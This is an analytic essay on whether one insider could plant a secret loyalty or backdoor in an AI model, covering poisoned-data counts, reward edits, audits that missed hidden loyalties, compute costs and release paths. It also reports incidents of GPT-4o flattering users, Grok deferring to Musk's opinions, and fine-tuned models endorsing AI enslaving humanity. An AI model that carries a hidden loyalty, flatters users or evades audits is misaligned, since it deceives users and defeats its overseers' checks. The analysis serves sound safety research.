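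Training on 200 prompts also involves more than that number suggests. The model went through the prompts five times and wrote eight answers to each one every time, producing 8,000 scored answers. In a comparison on one small model, about 50 poisoned examples in supervised fine-tuning had as much effect on familiar requests as 200 in reinforcement learning. But the reinforcement-learning backdoor carried over better to other kinds of harm, at 82 percent compared with 39 percent for fine-tuning with 200 examples.

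Guo and colleagues found attacking through a reward model the hardest of the three routes, because the attacker has to poison both the reward model and the data for the second round. Their own method uses long triggers, which are easier to spot. It also worked only for making a model comply with harmful requests, so it may not help someone who wanted to give the model a subtle political bias.

### Changing the reward itself

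All of these attackers changed only the data. An employee might instead be able to change how the training system computes the reward. Developers often combine several weighted signals. Suppose the total is a quality score plus w times a user approval score, and the assistant has written two answers to the same question. The numbers are invented.

| Answer | Quality | Approval | Total with w = 0.3 | Total with w = 0.5 |
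|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.87 | 1.05 |

Raising the weight changes only one number, but it switches training from favoring the frank answer to favoring the flattering one wherever the assistant writes two answers like these. In the first reinforcement-learning stage of OLMo 2 1B, 200 poisoned prompts would have made up 0.7 percent of the 29,689 prompts, while a new weight would have affected the score of every answer.

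The same is true of other parts of the scoring. If a language model does the grading, adding one sentence to its instructions can shift all its scores, and if a program does it, a line of code can have the same effect. Whether an engineer could make such an edit without a colleague's approval depends on the company's procedures.

In the poisoning study by Wang and colleagues, a modest change in the reward model made the assistant's answers 36 percent longer on average. The clean reward model gave the longer of two answers the higher score 42 percent of the time, and the poisoned one did so 50 percent of the time. Someone who could edit the reward directly would not need to reverse 16,500 preference labels to get this result, because a small bonus for length would be enough.

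Editing the reward has drawbacks for an insider, especially one who wants to stay hidden. Unless the new rule depends on a cue, it affects every user. Repeated rounds of training can also push the behavior much further than intended. In *Best-of-Venom*, the most successful assistants worked the company's name into almost every answer, even when the question had nothing to do with it. Finally, changing the reward cannot teach an assistant a behavior that it never produces during training.

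### The flattering GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after changing the reward used to train it. Users soon noticed that the model had become far too agreeable. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28 and published its account of the episode, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, in early May.

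OpenAI had made several changes at once, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User ratings can favor agreeable answers, so the new signal probably encouraged flattery too.

The update passed OpenAI's review. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test that specifically measured flattery, and it released the update anyway. It later called the release the wrong decision.

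So a change in the mix of reward signals can alter how a leading commercial model treats its users without any poisoned examples, and ordinary testing can miss the result if nobody measures that behavior. This case is much weaker evidence of what a saboteur could do. A team made these changes openly, for reasons that colleagues had considered and accepted, and OpenAI did not publish the weights or say how much each change contributed. Flattery is also unusually easy to produce by accident, because people reward it. An insider who wanted the model to favor a particular company would first have to find or build a signal that rewards doing so.

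The change affected ordinary conversations with a very large number of users, and OpenAI began to reverse it after about three days. Far fewer people would have seen a bias that appeared only when someone asked about one obscure subject.

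## Does a hidden loyalty need more data than a simple trigger?

A secret loyalty might take far more data to teach than a fixed trigger, because the model has to work out more for itself. In the most direct comparison, from May 2026, Lamerton and Roger trained both into the same model with the same method.

### A loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned the 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open chat model. They trained the models to encourage users who held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help one particular politician. In all other conversations, the models were supposed to behave like ordinary assistants.

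The 60,237 training conversations therefore included many in which the model refuses, either because the user has no such intention or because the plan would help someone else. The researchers tested the finished models on new conversations that a different language model wrote.

| Model | Showed the loyalty when it should | Behaved normally without the right intention | Behaved normally with another politician |
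|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% |
| 7 billion | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 32 billion | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
| 7 billion, no refusals in the data | 77.0% | 78.0% | 81% |

Each figure in the second column comes from 200 conversations, so it could be off by six or seven points. Auditors who only conversed with the model never exposed the loyalty when they did not know the politician's name, and seldom did when they knew only the name.

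For comparison, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model to answer an odd fixed phrase with a fixed sentence of affection for the politician. This behavior emerged between 640 and 832 training samples and reached 100 percent by 896. The hidden loyalty's training set was 67 times as large, but the loyalty appeared in only about 70 percent of the conversations where it should have. Because the training method was the same, Lamerton and Roger attribute the gap to the loyalty's greater complexity.

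The factor of 67 probably overstates the difference. Lamerton and Roger describe the loyalty as requiring the full training set, but they report no attempt to install it with a smaller one, so the minimum could be well below the 60,237 they used. All three model sizes also stopped at about 70 percent. Larger models usually learn more from each example, so if a shortage of data had held the models back, the largest would probably have done best. The unfamiliar style of the test conversations may have limited the score instead, in which case a smaller training set might have done as well.

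The fixed trigger was also still imprecise at 896 samples. At about 1,024 samples, the model gave its fixed sentence to 21 percent of inputs that lacked the trigger, and this rate fell to 1 percent only by 16,000. The loyalty misfired on 1.5 to 2.5 percent of conversations that lacked the intention meant to activate it. An insider who wants a fixed trigger that works and rarely misfires would therefore need between 1,000 and 16,000 samples. The loyalty's training set was less than four times the upper figure.

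The last row of the table shows that some of the loyalty's data served to limit when it appeared. The model trained without refusals showed the loyalty about as often as the other models, but it also encouraged 39 percent of users whose extreme plans were directed *against* the politician and 19 percent of those whose plans would help another one. (A check by hand suggests the second figure should be nearer 13 percent.) It misfired most often for politicians who resembled the intended one. It seems to have learned to go along with extreme talk about this politician and others like him, while the refusals seem to have taught the other models to do so only when the plans would help him.

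The loyalty was also less reliable in conversations unlike its training data. Lamerton and Roger used Petri, an automated auditing program that plays the user, and gave it the politician's name and the conditions that set off the behavior. Each of the three main models showed the loyalty in 40 to 50 percent of its 20 conversations. Those figures are doubtful, because the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of its conversations. Lamerton and Roger think the training produced an especially narrow behavior and that an attacker with better data could widen it. They did not test how much more data that would take.

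### The same loyalty in more clean data

Lamerton and Roger also trained three 7-billion-parameter models on data with a much smaller share of poisoned conversations. They kept exposures to poisoned conversations at about 48,000, counting repeats, and added ordinary conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. The totals in the table are calculated from the rates.

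| Poison rate | Conversations in total, with repeats | Showed the loyalty when it should |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | About 384,000 | 61.5% |
| 6.25% | About 768,000 | 64.5% |
| 3.125% | About 1.5 million | 55.5% |

The clean data grew more than fourfold from the first run to the last, but the activation rate showed no clear trend. (The margins of error are again about seven points.) This suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data for a narrow loyalty too, although Souly and colleagues tested simple triggers over a much wider, hundredfold range.

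The lowest rate is close to what an insider might face, since 60,237 poisoned conversations would make up 2.9 percent of the 2.1 million supervised fine-tuning examples in the Olmo 3 procedure. But few WildChat users are likely to propose extreme acts on behalf of this politician, so the clean data had little to counteract the loyalty, as with a rare trigger.

In tests with Petri, these three models showed the loyalty much less often than the main ones. Petri, when given the politician and the conditions, triggered the loyalty in 3 of 60 conversations, all with the 6.25 percent model. So even 48,000 exposures did not ensure that the loyalty would appear outside the kind of conversation used in training.

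### Three thousand demonstrations of a milder loyalty

Three months earlier, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had trained a model with what they called a secret loyalty, a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in discussions of policy. In *AuditBench*, they implanted this and 13 other hidden behaviors in Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, to create a varied set of test cases for people who audit models.

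They installed each behavior in two ways. They trained one version of the model on 3,000 conversations meant to demonstrate the behavior, including borderline cases where it should not appear, and 3,000 ordinary conversations. They trained the other on 40,000 synthetic documents describing fictional tests in which the model had shown the behavior. With both methods, the models displayed their behaviors more strongly than the original Llama, even after further training that made them less likely to admit to the behaviors.

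The 3,000 demonstrations are about a twentieth of Lamerton and Roger's training set, and they worked in a larger model. But the Russian preference is a mild tilt in ordinary answers, with no precise conditions to learn. Lamerton and Roger also counted how often a specific harmful behavior appeared, while Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model rate each behavior in 50 scenarios on a ten-point scale. Sheshadri and colleagues' model was playing a fictional assistant, which a system prompt named in every test. All 14 behaviors received the same amount of data, so the study doesn't show that 3,000 is the minimum. Lamerton and Roger's 60,237 isn't a known minimum either.

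Researchers call models like these model organisms, after the animals that biologists breed to study a disease. *Your model organisms might be fried*, a post that accompanies a set of experiments, warns that implanting a behavior can damage a model in unrelated ways, making it less coherent and less like anything a company would release. The amount of data that works in a damaged model could be too small for an insider, whose colleagues would probably notice the damage.

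### What would the training have to teach?

Neither study shows how much more data an attacker would need to instill a loyalty that the model has to interpret for itself. In *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* (February 2026), Kwon expects the requirement to grow a good deal, because a loyalty has to carry over to situations that the attacker did not foresee. Suppose the poisoned conversations show a model giving unusually frank advice to users who say they want to help a certain government. The model could learn only that and still do nothing for the government when someone asks it to write software for a rival's army. Kwon doesn't estimate how many more examples the model would need to generalize that far.

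The commenter who disagreed with Kwon imagined a prompt telling a current chat model that it secretly serves a well-known organization and should act when a certain word comes up. The model could follow that prompt without extra training. Its training data also includes a great deal of text by people with hidden agendas, such as advertisers and propagandists, so it has already learned what covert partiality looks like. The commenter therefore expects that training a model to be secretly loyal to any reasonably well-known principal would take fairly little data.

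The amount of information in a behavior is a poor guide to how many examples it needs, because training adjusts the weights in small steps. Specifying a hidden loyalty could take very little information. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives an upper estimate of 2,000 possible principals. If a model already represents each of them, picking one takes roughly log₂ 2,000 ≈ 11 bits, less than three random letters carry. But the backdoor that pairs a fixed phrase with a fixed reply also takes very little information to specify, and it still needed at least 640 samples.

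The thought experiment shows that a model can play a loyal agent when prompted, and neither side disputes this. The prompt states the goal outright and stays in the model's context for the whole conversation. Poisoned examples usually only illustrate the goal, and afterwards the model has to behave the same way without a reminder, despite everything else the developer has trained it to do.

The essay on secretly loyal AIs is closer to the commenter's view. Its author expects that models already understand a principal's goals well enough, or soon will, and thinks the remaining risk for the attacker is misgeneralization, in which the model learns something other than what the attacker intended. For example, an attacker who wants a model to lean slightly toward Kim Jong Un on subjects such as sanctions might instead get one that favors authoritarian governments in general, which people would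 notice. The author sees little evidence that this will hold attackers back, and cites Lamerton and Roger's models, which behaved as intended. But the model that Lamerton and Roger trained without refusals did misgeneralize, much as the essay describes, so the intended behavior depended on extra data that taught the model where the loyalty ended.

### Broad changes from narrow data

Experiments have changed a model's behavior across many subjects using a small, specific dataset, which supports the commenter's side. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The examples contained no opinions and nothing about politics or AI.

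The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, according to Nature Asia's Japanese press summary (2026). It also gave misaligned answers to about 20 percent of a chosen set of unrelated questions, which the original model never did. Some answers recommended violence, and others said AI should enslave humanity. The researchers call this emergent misalignment and also found it in other models, including an open Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. For the same number of training steps, models trained on fewer distinct examples of insecure code were less misaligned, so the variety of the data mattered as well as the amount of training.

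*Emergent Misalignment*, the earlier version of the paper, reports two other results that bear on loyalties. If the user in the training data asks for insecure code for a computer security class, the model does not become broadly misaligned, even though the code is just as insecure. The model therefore seems to learn what the examples suggest about the assistant's character. And if the training data contains insecure code only when a trigger is present, the misalignment appears only with the trigger. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a similar experiment on Llama-3.1-8B with 6,000 triggered conversations that gave risky financial advice. With the trigger, about 62 percent of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, averaged over four kinds of trigger. Confining the misalignment better to triggered conversations required an additional method developed for the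 paper.

The smallest datasets come from Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. A model trained on 208 examples of outdated bird names behaved in unrelated conversations as though it were the nineteenth century. Training on 90 details from Adolf Hitler's biography, none of which gave his name, led a model to adopt his persona and become broadly misaligned.

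They also produced what they call inductive backdoors, where the model works out both the trigger and the behavior by generalizing. They trained a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in the later *Terminator* films. When they told it the year was 1984, the year of the first film, it adopted the murderous goals of that film's robot, though no training example showed this.

The table compares these counts with those for loyalties and for the fixed trigger.

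| Study | Behavior | Poisoned or special examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betley, Cocola and colleagues | Adopt a historical persona | 90 | Persona adopted, with broad misalignment |
| Betley, Cocola and colleagues | Act as if in the nineteenth century | 208 | Appeared in unrelated conversations |
| Lamerton and Roger | Fixed sentence after a fixed phrase | 896 | 100% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Slight preference for Russia | 3,000 | Stronger than in the original model |
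| Betley, Warncke and colleagues | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | 6,000 | About 20% |
| *The Persona Hierarchy Model* | Misaligned answers with a trigger | 6,000 | About 62% |
| Lamerton and Roger | Encourage extreme acts for one politician | 60,237 | About 70% |

More complex behaviors did not consistently need more examples. Training a model to adopt a whole persona took fewer examples than training it to produce one fixed sentence, which favors the commenter's view that training can draw on what the model already knows. An attacker may need only a few hundred examples to call up something the model already represents as a unit, such as a famous person or an era.

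But none of these experiments gave a model a goal to pursue over time. The researchers mostly asked short questions and judged the answers. A model that answers questions like Hitler has not shown that it would look for chances to act on his behalf, hold back when acting would be unwise, or keep to the same purpose through a long task. Kwon raised this objection to the persona experiments, and the commenter replied that a loyal assistant is just another persona and no harder to describe than a dictator, but admitted not knowing whether training would confirm this.

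The broad changes were also often easy to notice. An assistant that endorses enslaving humanity in ordinary conversation would fail a company's basic tests. The model generalized from insecure code to broad malice, which the researchers had not planned. An insider who wants a model to favor one company and otherwise behave normally needs much more control over the result. In the experiments so far, most of the extra data went into this control, as with the refusals in Lamerton and Roger's training set.

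Betley and colleagues say that much about emergent misalignment remains unresolved, and they call for a science that can predict when it will happen. Until researchers can make such predictions, an insider could not calculate in advance how a given set of poisoned examples would change a model's behavior.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

A 2025 incident shows that a model can come to defer to one person even though, as far as is publicly known, nobody trained it to. In July, soon after xAI released Grok 4, users saw in its displayed reasoning that it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on divisive subjects, such as the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. xAI said this was unintended. By its account, when a user asked for Grok's opinion, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that, as xAI's model, it should find out what xAI or Musk had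 said. The company changed the system prompt to discourage this.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* cites the behavior as a sign that the threat is realistic. If xAI's explanation is right, the model behaved this way because it knew who had made it, without any poisoned examples. That supports the commenter's argument, at least for a principal as closely tied to the model as its maker's chief executive. A model has no such link to an outside company or a foreign government, so an insider would still have to create one.

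The incident is weak evidence about secret loyalty. Grok searched for Musk's opinions openly enough that users noticed within days, and nothing suggests it acted to advance his interests. Outsiders also can't check xAI's account of the cause, because the company has not published the training data.

### No published example of a broad loyalty

A diagram in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* plots loyalties by activation breadth (the range of situations in which the loyalty shows itself) and action breadth (how far the model chooses its own actions). Fixed triggers are low on both, and Lamerton and Roger's models are only slightly higher. The most serious case, high on both, is a model that recognizes opportunities itself and decides what to do with them.

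No published model organism appears to have a loyalty of that kind, though some newer work has moved toward it. *Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs* continued the training of Lamerton and Roger's 1.5-billion-parameter model. The original model used almost only two kinds of response, while the new version used five and was better at ignoring other politicians. The situations that triggered it were still those from the original training, so the further training changed what the model did but not when it acted.

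The paper stresses that it tested one small model with one principal and relied on another language model to judge nearly everything. In its tests, the original model behaved normally with other politicians only 74 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent in Lamerton and Roger's tests. Measurements of these loyalties evidently depend a good deal on how the test conversations are written.

Shamsi, in *Secret-Loyalty Model Organisms*, released small Qwen models with deliberately harmless loyalties, such as a preference for one soft-drink brand over its rival or the belief that *Shrek* is the best film ever made. Some are labeled "broad" and "contextual", meaning they activate on relevant topics without a trigger and fit their responses to the situation. The release includes no measurements of how well this works. A model that promotes *Shrek* whenever films come up also makes no judgment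 about risk or opportunity, so it is closer to a bias with varied wording than to an agent with a purpose.

Researchers working on the problem still consider the question open. *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, a project description from the research training program MATS, includes the question of how broad a model organism's activation and actions can be.

The lack of an example does not show that a broad loyalty needs an impractical amount of data. Few people have tried to make one, and the models they used may be too small to plan on anyone's behalf, however much data they receive. Researchers also have reason to withhold details that an attacker could copy, so a successful attempt might not be published in full. An engineer who wanted to create such a loyalty would find no published figure for the data required and would have to run experiments to find it.

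## How much computing would one person need?

An insider who adds poisoned examples to a planned run needs almost no extra computing, but one who starts a separate fine-tuning job needs more. A simple formula gives the approximate amount:

operations ≈ 6 × N × T

N is the number of weights the model uses for each token, T is the number of tokens it trains on (counting repeats), and an operation is one multiplication or addition. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells fine-tuning, explains where most of the operations come from. To predict a token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per weight. Training then works backward from the error, using about two more operations per weight to pass the error to earlier layers and two more to calculate how each weight should change. The total is about six operations per weight for each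 token, or 6 × N × T. The formula leaves out the extra arithmetic for relating the tokens of a text to one another, which can be significant in very long texts.

### Adding to a run the company has planned

The 250 documents in the gibberish experiment held 420,000 tokens. Training the 13-billion-parameter model on them takes about 3.3 × 10^16 operations. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip for AI, would do that in under two minutes at an assumed 3 × 10^14 operations a second. A hypothetical model that used a trillion parameters for every token would need about 2.3 hours on the same chip. The documents may not add any computing to a training run with a fixed number of tokens, because the run would leave out other text to make room for them.

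Larger amounts of poison don't change this much. Training the trillion-weight model on the agent experiment's 100 million poisoned tokens would take about 560 hours on one H100. For comparison, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train Grok 4.

### Running a separate job

Lamerton and Roger used 60,237 conversations to instill their narrow loyalty, and trained for about 1.35 passes through the data. They do not give the length of the conversations, so suppose each has 1,000 tokens. The model then trains on about 81 million tokens. For their largest model, with 32 billion weights, the formula gives

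6 × (32 × 10^9) × (81 × 10^6) ≈ 1.6 × 10^19 operations

or about 15 hours on one H100. The cloud company Together AI rents H100s for $3.99 an hour, which puts the cost at about $58. The table compares this job with the same job on the trillion-weight model and with Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which it describes as the largest known training run.

| Training run | Operations | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
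| 60,237 conversations, 32 billion weights | 1.6 × 10^19 | About 15 |
| 60,237 conversations, 1 trillion weights | 4.9 × 10^20 | About 450 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 246 million |

The job on the trillion-weight model would cost about $1,800 at the same rental price and take about a millionth of the operations used to train Grok 4.

The assumptions could be off by a factor of a few in either direction. Lamerton and Roger's test conversations averaged about ten turns, so if the training conversations were similar, 1,000 tokens may be too few. At 3,000 tokens, the smaller job would take 43 hours. But Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 imply that each H100 did about 5.6 × 10^14 operations a second, almost twice the assumed speed. Epoch AI warns that it based its Grok 4 estimates on vague public statements by xAI. None of these corrections would come near to making up a millionfold difference.

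The trillion-weight example is also a high estimate because it assumes a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. According to Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*, the open model Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights but uses 32 billion per token, so the formula gives the same 15 hours for it as for the much smaller dense model.

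### Low-rank fine-tuning

Lamerton and Roger needed less computing than the formula suggests, because they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A model stores most of its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA freezes each matrix W and trains two much smaller ones, A and B, whose product it adds to the original:

W′ = W + γBA

where γ is a constant. Suppose W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, or 16 million weights. Lamerton and Roger used a rank of 16, which means that A and B would each have 16 × 4,000 = 64,000 weights. The training then adjusts 128,000 weights, less than 1 percent of the original number.

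The frozen matrix still takes part in the prediction and in passing the error backward, so LoRA saves only the last third of the arithmetic. For a matrix of width d and a rank of r, the number of multiply-add pairs per token falls from 3d² to 2d² + 6dr, or from 48 million to 32.4 million in the example. The 15-hour job would take about 10 hours. (Lamerton and Roger also kept comparing the model with the original on ordinary conversations, which adds some of that time back.)

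Even this saving can disappear if LoRA learns more slowly. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on a model with 600 million weights. LoRA needed 13 to 56 percent more training steps to reach the same level and used 85 to 95 percent as much computing in total. Each figure comes from a single run.

LoRA reduces the memory needed for fine-tuning much more than it reduces the arithmetic. Full fine-tuning commonly stores 16 bytes per weight, four for the weight itself and the rest for the quantities used to adjust it. For a model with 3 billion weights, *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) calculates 48 gigabytes for full fine-tuning and about 12 for LoRA. At the same rates, a trillion weights would need 16 terabytes, the memory of 200 H100s, or about 4 terabytes with LoRA. Full fine-tuning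 of the trillion-weight model would therefore occupy 200 chips for a little over two hours, rather than one chip for 450 hours, and would take longer if the chips lose time exchanging data.

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found full fine-tuning at least as good as LoRA in all 72 comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98 percent of the improvement. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but fell increasingly behind when the data held more information than the added weights could store. By the company's rules of thumb, 60 million tokens of text contain at most about 60 million bits and a rank-16 LoRA on a model with 8 billion weights can store roughly 96 million, so Lamerton and Roger's data would fit.

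These comparisons use ordinary training data, however, and the few attempts to implant agent backdoors with LoRA gave mixed results.

### What fine-tuning costs commercially

Commercial prices are a useful check on these estimates because they cover memory, idle time and the seller's margin. The table applies late-2026 prices to the example's 81 million tokens.

| Model | Weights used per token, of total | Seller | Price per million tokens | Cost of the job |
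|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion of 27 billion | Together AI | $1.05 | $85 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion of 27 billion | Thinking Machines | $4.10 | $334 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 32 billion of 1 trillion | Thinking Machines | $4.84 | $394 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 32 billion of 1 trillion | Together AI | $15.00 | $1,220 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 104 billion of 2.8 trillion | Thinking Machines | $32.00 | $2,600 |

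Together AI charges 2.5 times as much for direct preference optimization, which would bring the Kimi K2.6 job to about $3,050.

At the rental price, the formula gives about $0.60 per million tokens for the Qwen model, a little over half of what Together AI charges. For Kimi K2.6 it gives $0.71, and the sellers charge 7 and 21 times that. Much of the difference probably comes from having to hold a trillion weights in memory across many chips, which the formula leaves out. Even so, the highest price in the table is less than a typical engineer earns in a month.

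An employee would not pay these prices, since the company owns or rents the chips. Frontier developers also keep their models' sizes secret, so the open models are only a guide.

### Reinforcement learning costs more

Reinforcement learning also takes computing for the model to write its answers, usually several for each prompt. According to Thinking Machines, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, or 5.3 million answers in total. If each answer had 5,000 tokens, the model wrote and trained on about 27 billion tokens.

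Thinking Machines charges $4.22 per million tokens to generate text with DeepSeek-V3.1, a model from the company that made R1-Zero, and $3.72 per million to train it. At those prices, a training run the size of R1-Zero's would cost about $210,000, roughly 700 times as much as fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3.1 on the example's 81 million tokens.

Poisoning such a run takes far less computing than the run itself. Guo and colleagues' models wrote 8,000 answers to 200 poisoned prompts, which would cost about $320 under the same assumptions, not counting the scoring. An insider who tampers with the reward during the company's own run pays nothing, but anyone who wanted to test the effect beforehand at full scale would have to pay for a run like R1-Zero's.

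### Failed attempts, tests and data

The estimates so far assume that the insider succeeds on the first try. Pallakonda and colleagues ran 161 fine-tuning jobs to map when their backdoor worked. Repeating the trillion-weight job 161 times would take about 73,000 H100-hours, worth about $290,000 at the rental price.

Rehearsing an attack on pretraining is more expensive, because each trial means training a model from scratch. The formula gives about 19,000 H100-hours for training one of Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter models, and about 233,000 for all 72 models, worth roughly $930,000. An insider who only wanted the model to produce gibberish could rely on their published result. For a behavior nobody has studied, the insider would have to run new trials or risk failure.

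Thorough testing can cost about as much as training. Hu and colleagues had each agent answer about 1,000 prompts 32 times for each of two triggers, or about 64,000 answers per agent. At 1,000 tokens per answer, generating them with Kimi K2.6 would cost about $350, close to the $394 for training it.

Producing the poisoned data is also cheap. Lamerton and Roger generated their training conversations with two open models, DeepSeek 3.1 and Llama 3.3. At Together AI's prices, generating 60 million tokens costs between about $70 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and $900 with Kimi K3, not counting the instructions and earlier turns the models would also have to read.

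### Editing the weights directly

Model editing is a published technique that calculates changes to a few weights instead of training the model on a dataset. Some well-known methods add a small correction to one matrix, much like the BA in LoRA, so that the model completes a particular statement differently. This needs very little computing. But each edit changes something narrow, such as a single fact, and often fails to carry over to other facts that follow from it. Making many edits in succession can also damage the model's general abilities. The technique is therefore much better suited to making a model give a fixed wrong answer than to giving it a loyalty that must affect its behavior in many situations.

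Editing and separate fine-tuning both leave the insider with an altered copy of the model. That copy still has to become the version the company releases.

### Would the job stand out?

AI companies use so much computing that even the trillion-weight job would be a tiny share of the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s in December 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 2.2 million). About half of its computing that year went to research and development. At that rate, the 450-hour job would use two seconds of the research capacity, and 161 repetitions would use five minutes.

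Large experiments are also common enough to hide small ones. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that one data center could repeat GPT-4's training more than 20 times a month. Leaked data reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggest that GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 older Nvidia chips for 90 to 100 days. An Epoch AI researcher in the same article counts an H100 as three of those chips. At that rate, the trillion-weight job needs about one forty-thousandth of the computing used to train GPT-4.

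These are totals for whole companies, and no developer appears to publish the size of single jobs or how much computing one engineer may use. Chips are scarce inside the companies too. The researcher quoted by Transformer thought it would be "pretty irresponsible" for OpenAI to tie up half its chips in one long run, because it needs them for users and experiments. A colleague waiting for 200 chips might well ask who is using them, even if the job is too small to notice in the monthly total. Whether anyone checks what the job does depends on the company's logs and approvals.

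Computing is therefore unlikely to stop an employee who wants a fixed trigger or a narrow loyalty, since a few successful jobs would use less of it than many legitimate experiments do. It could become the limit for a behavior that takes long trial and error on a full-size model. A thousand attempts on the trillion-weight model would use 450,000 H100-hours. That is only half an hour of OpenAI's research capacity, but it is worth $1.8 million, and one person would probably struggle to explain using that much. Broad loyalties are the most likely to need that many attempts, but nobody has demonstrated one yet, so the number is a guess.

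## Could one engineer with ordinary access do the whole job alone?

An engineer can probably get enough computing for a narrow change and can have other models write the data. The result is a poisoned dataset or an altered copy of a model, which is of little use until the company releases a model that carries the change. For the whole job to succeed, the change must enter a training run that the company will use, survive later training, pass the company's tests, reach release, carry over into the next model, and be useful to someone.

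No published experiment appears to cover all six steps, and the experimenters had an advantage at each step they covered. They chose the clean data, the learning rate, the later training and the tests, and they could repeat failed runs. An engineer at a company decides at most one or two of these things and may get only one attempt. Souly and colleagues came closest to an engineer's position when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service, because they could not see how the service trained the model. But they supplied every example in the dataset, and nobody had to approve the result.

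| Step | Evidence from experiments | Evidence from incidents | Access it presumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter a real run | None; researchers placed the poison themselves | None for poisoned data; ByteDance accused an intern of disrupting a training project | Permission to add data or change the reward |
| Survive later training | Yes for some triggers in small models; mostly no for a general bias | None | Nothing further |
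| Pass evaluation | Partial, against small audits | GPT-4o's flattery, by accident | Nothing further, but the engineer does not choose the tests |
| Reach release | None | Two edits to Grok's system prompt; no known poisoned model | More than ordinary access, unless colleagues release the model unaware |
| Last into the next model | None for a trigger or a loyalty | None | The same access again, or data that the company reuses |
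| Be of use to someone | Only in simulated tasks | None | Use of the released model and, for a backdoor, a way to show it the trigger |

### From a dataset to a released model

Ordinary access most clearly covers the first step in supervised fine-tuning, where adding examples may be the engineer's job. Other routes are harder. Editing the pretraining corpus after the company's filters had run would be unusual, and a company can make the filtered corpus read-only for most staff. Preference labels often come from crowd workers whom the engineer may not be able to identify, so influencing the labels through them would mean recruiting strangers. Where a language model grades answers against a written list of principles, an engineer could try to edit the list, but it is short and many colleagues know it well.

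The changes a lone insider could make with the least data are also the easiest for a colleague to read. A change spread through bulk data is harder to spot but less certain to work.

Researchers have studied whether a backdoor survives later training more than any other step. Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor survived three stages of clean post-training almost intact. However, their supervised stage had about 144,000 examples, while the Olmo 3 procedure has 2.1 million, about 15 times as many. Souly and colleagues found that 100,000 clean examples could remove a backdoor planted at the start of fine-tuning. An engineer who adds data near the end avoids most of this later training, but a colleague may still schedule another round.

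In January 2026, Davidson wrote in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* that black-box audits, in which testers see only the model's answers, could probably catch a secret loyalty at that time. Four months later, Lamerton and Roger reported that such audits never exposed their model's loyalty when the auditors did not know the politician's name. These claims are compatible because Davidson had in mind a model that uses all its strategic ability to serve its principal, which should give auditors more to find than a loyalty that appears only under narrow conditions. A company's own auditors could also examine the training data and the weights.

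How hard the release step is depends on where the poison is. If it is in a training run the company had already planned, colleagues will release the model without knowing it is poisoned. If the engineer has an altered copy, other people have to adopt it. They would probably do so only if it beat the current model on the company's own measures, so the engineer would need to make a real improvement as well as a hidden change.

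Someone could instead replace the official model without permission. Davidson suspects that frontier companies do not yet reliably prevent this. If so, he thinks replacement is probably the easiest path to a secretly loyal model, and it involves no data poisoning. He gives no evidence about any particular company, and an engineer who is allowed to run fine-tuning jobs may not be able to change the model that customers use.

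Companies also replace their models often. Altered weights are lost when the company trains the next model from scratch, so unless the engineer poisoned a dataset that the company keeps using, they have to do the job again each time. If each attempt had an 80 percent chance of going unnoticed, five in a row would go unnoticed only 33 percent of the time (0.8^5).

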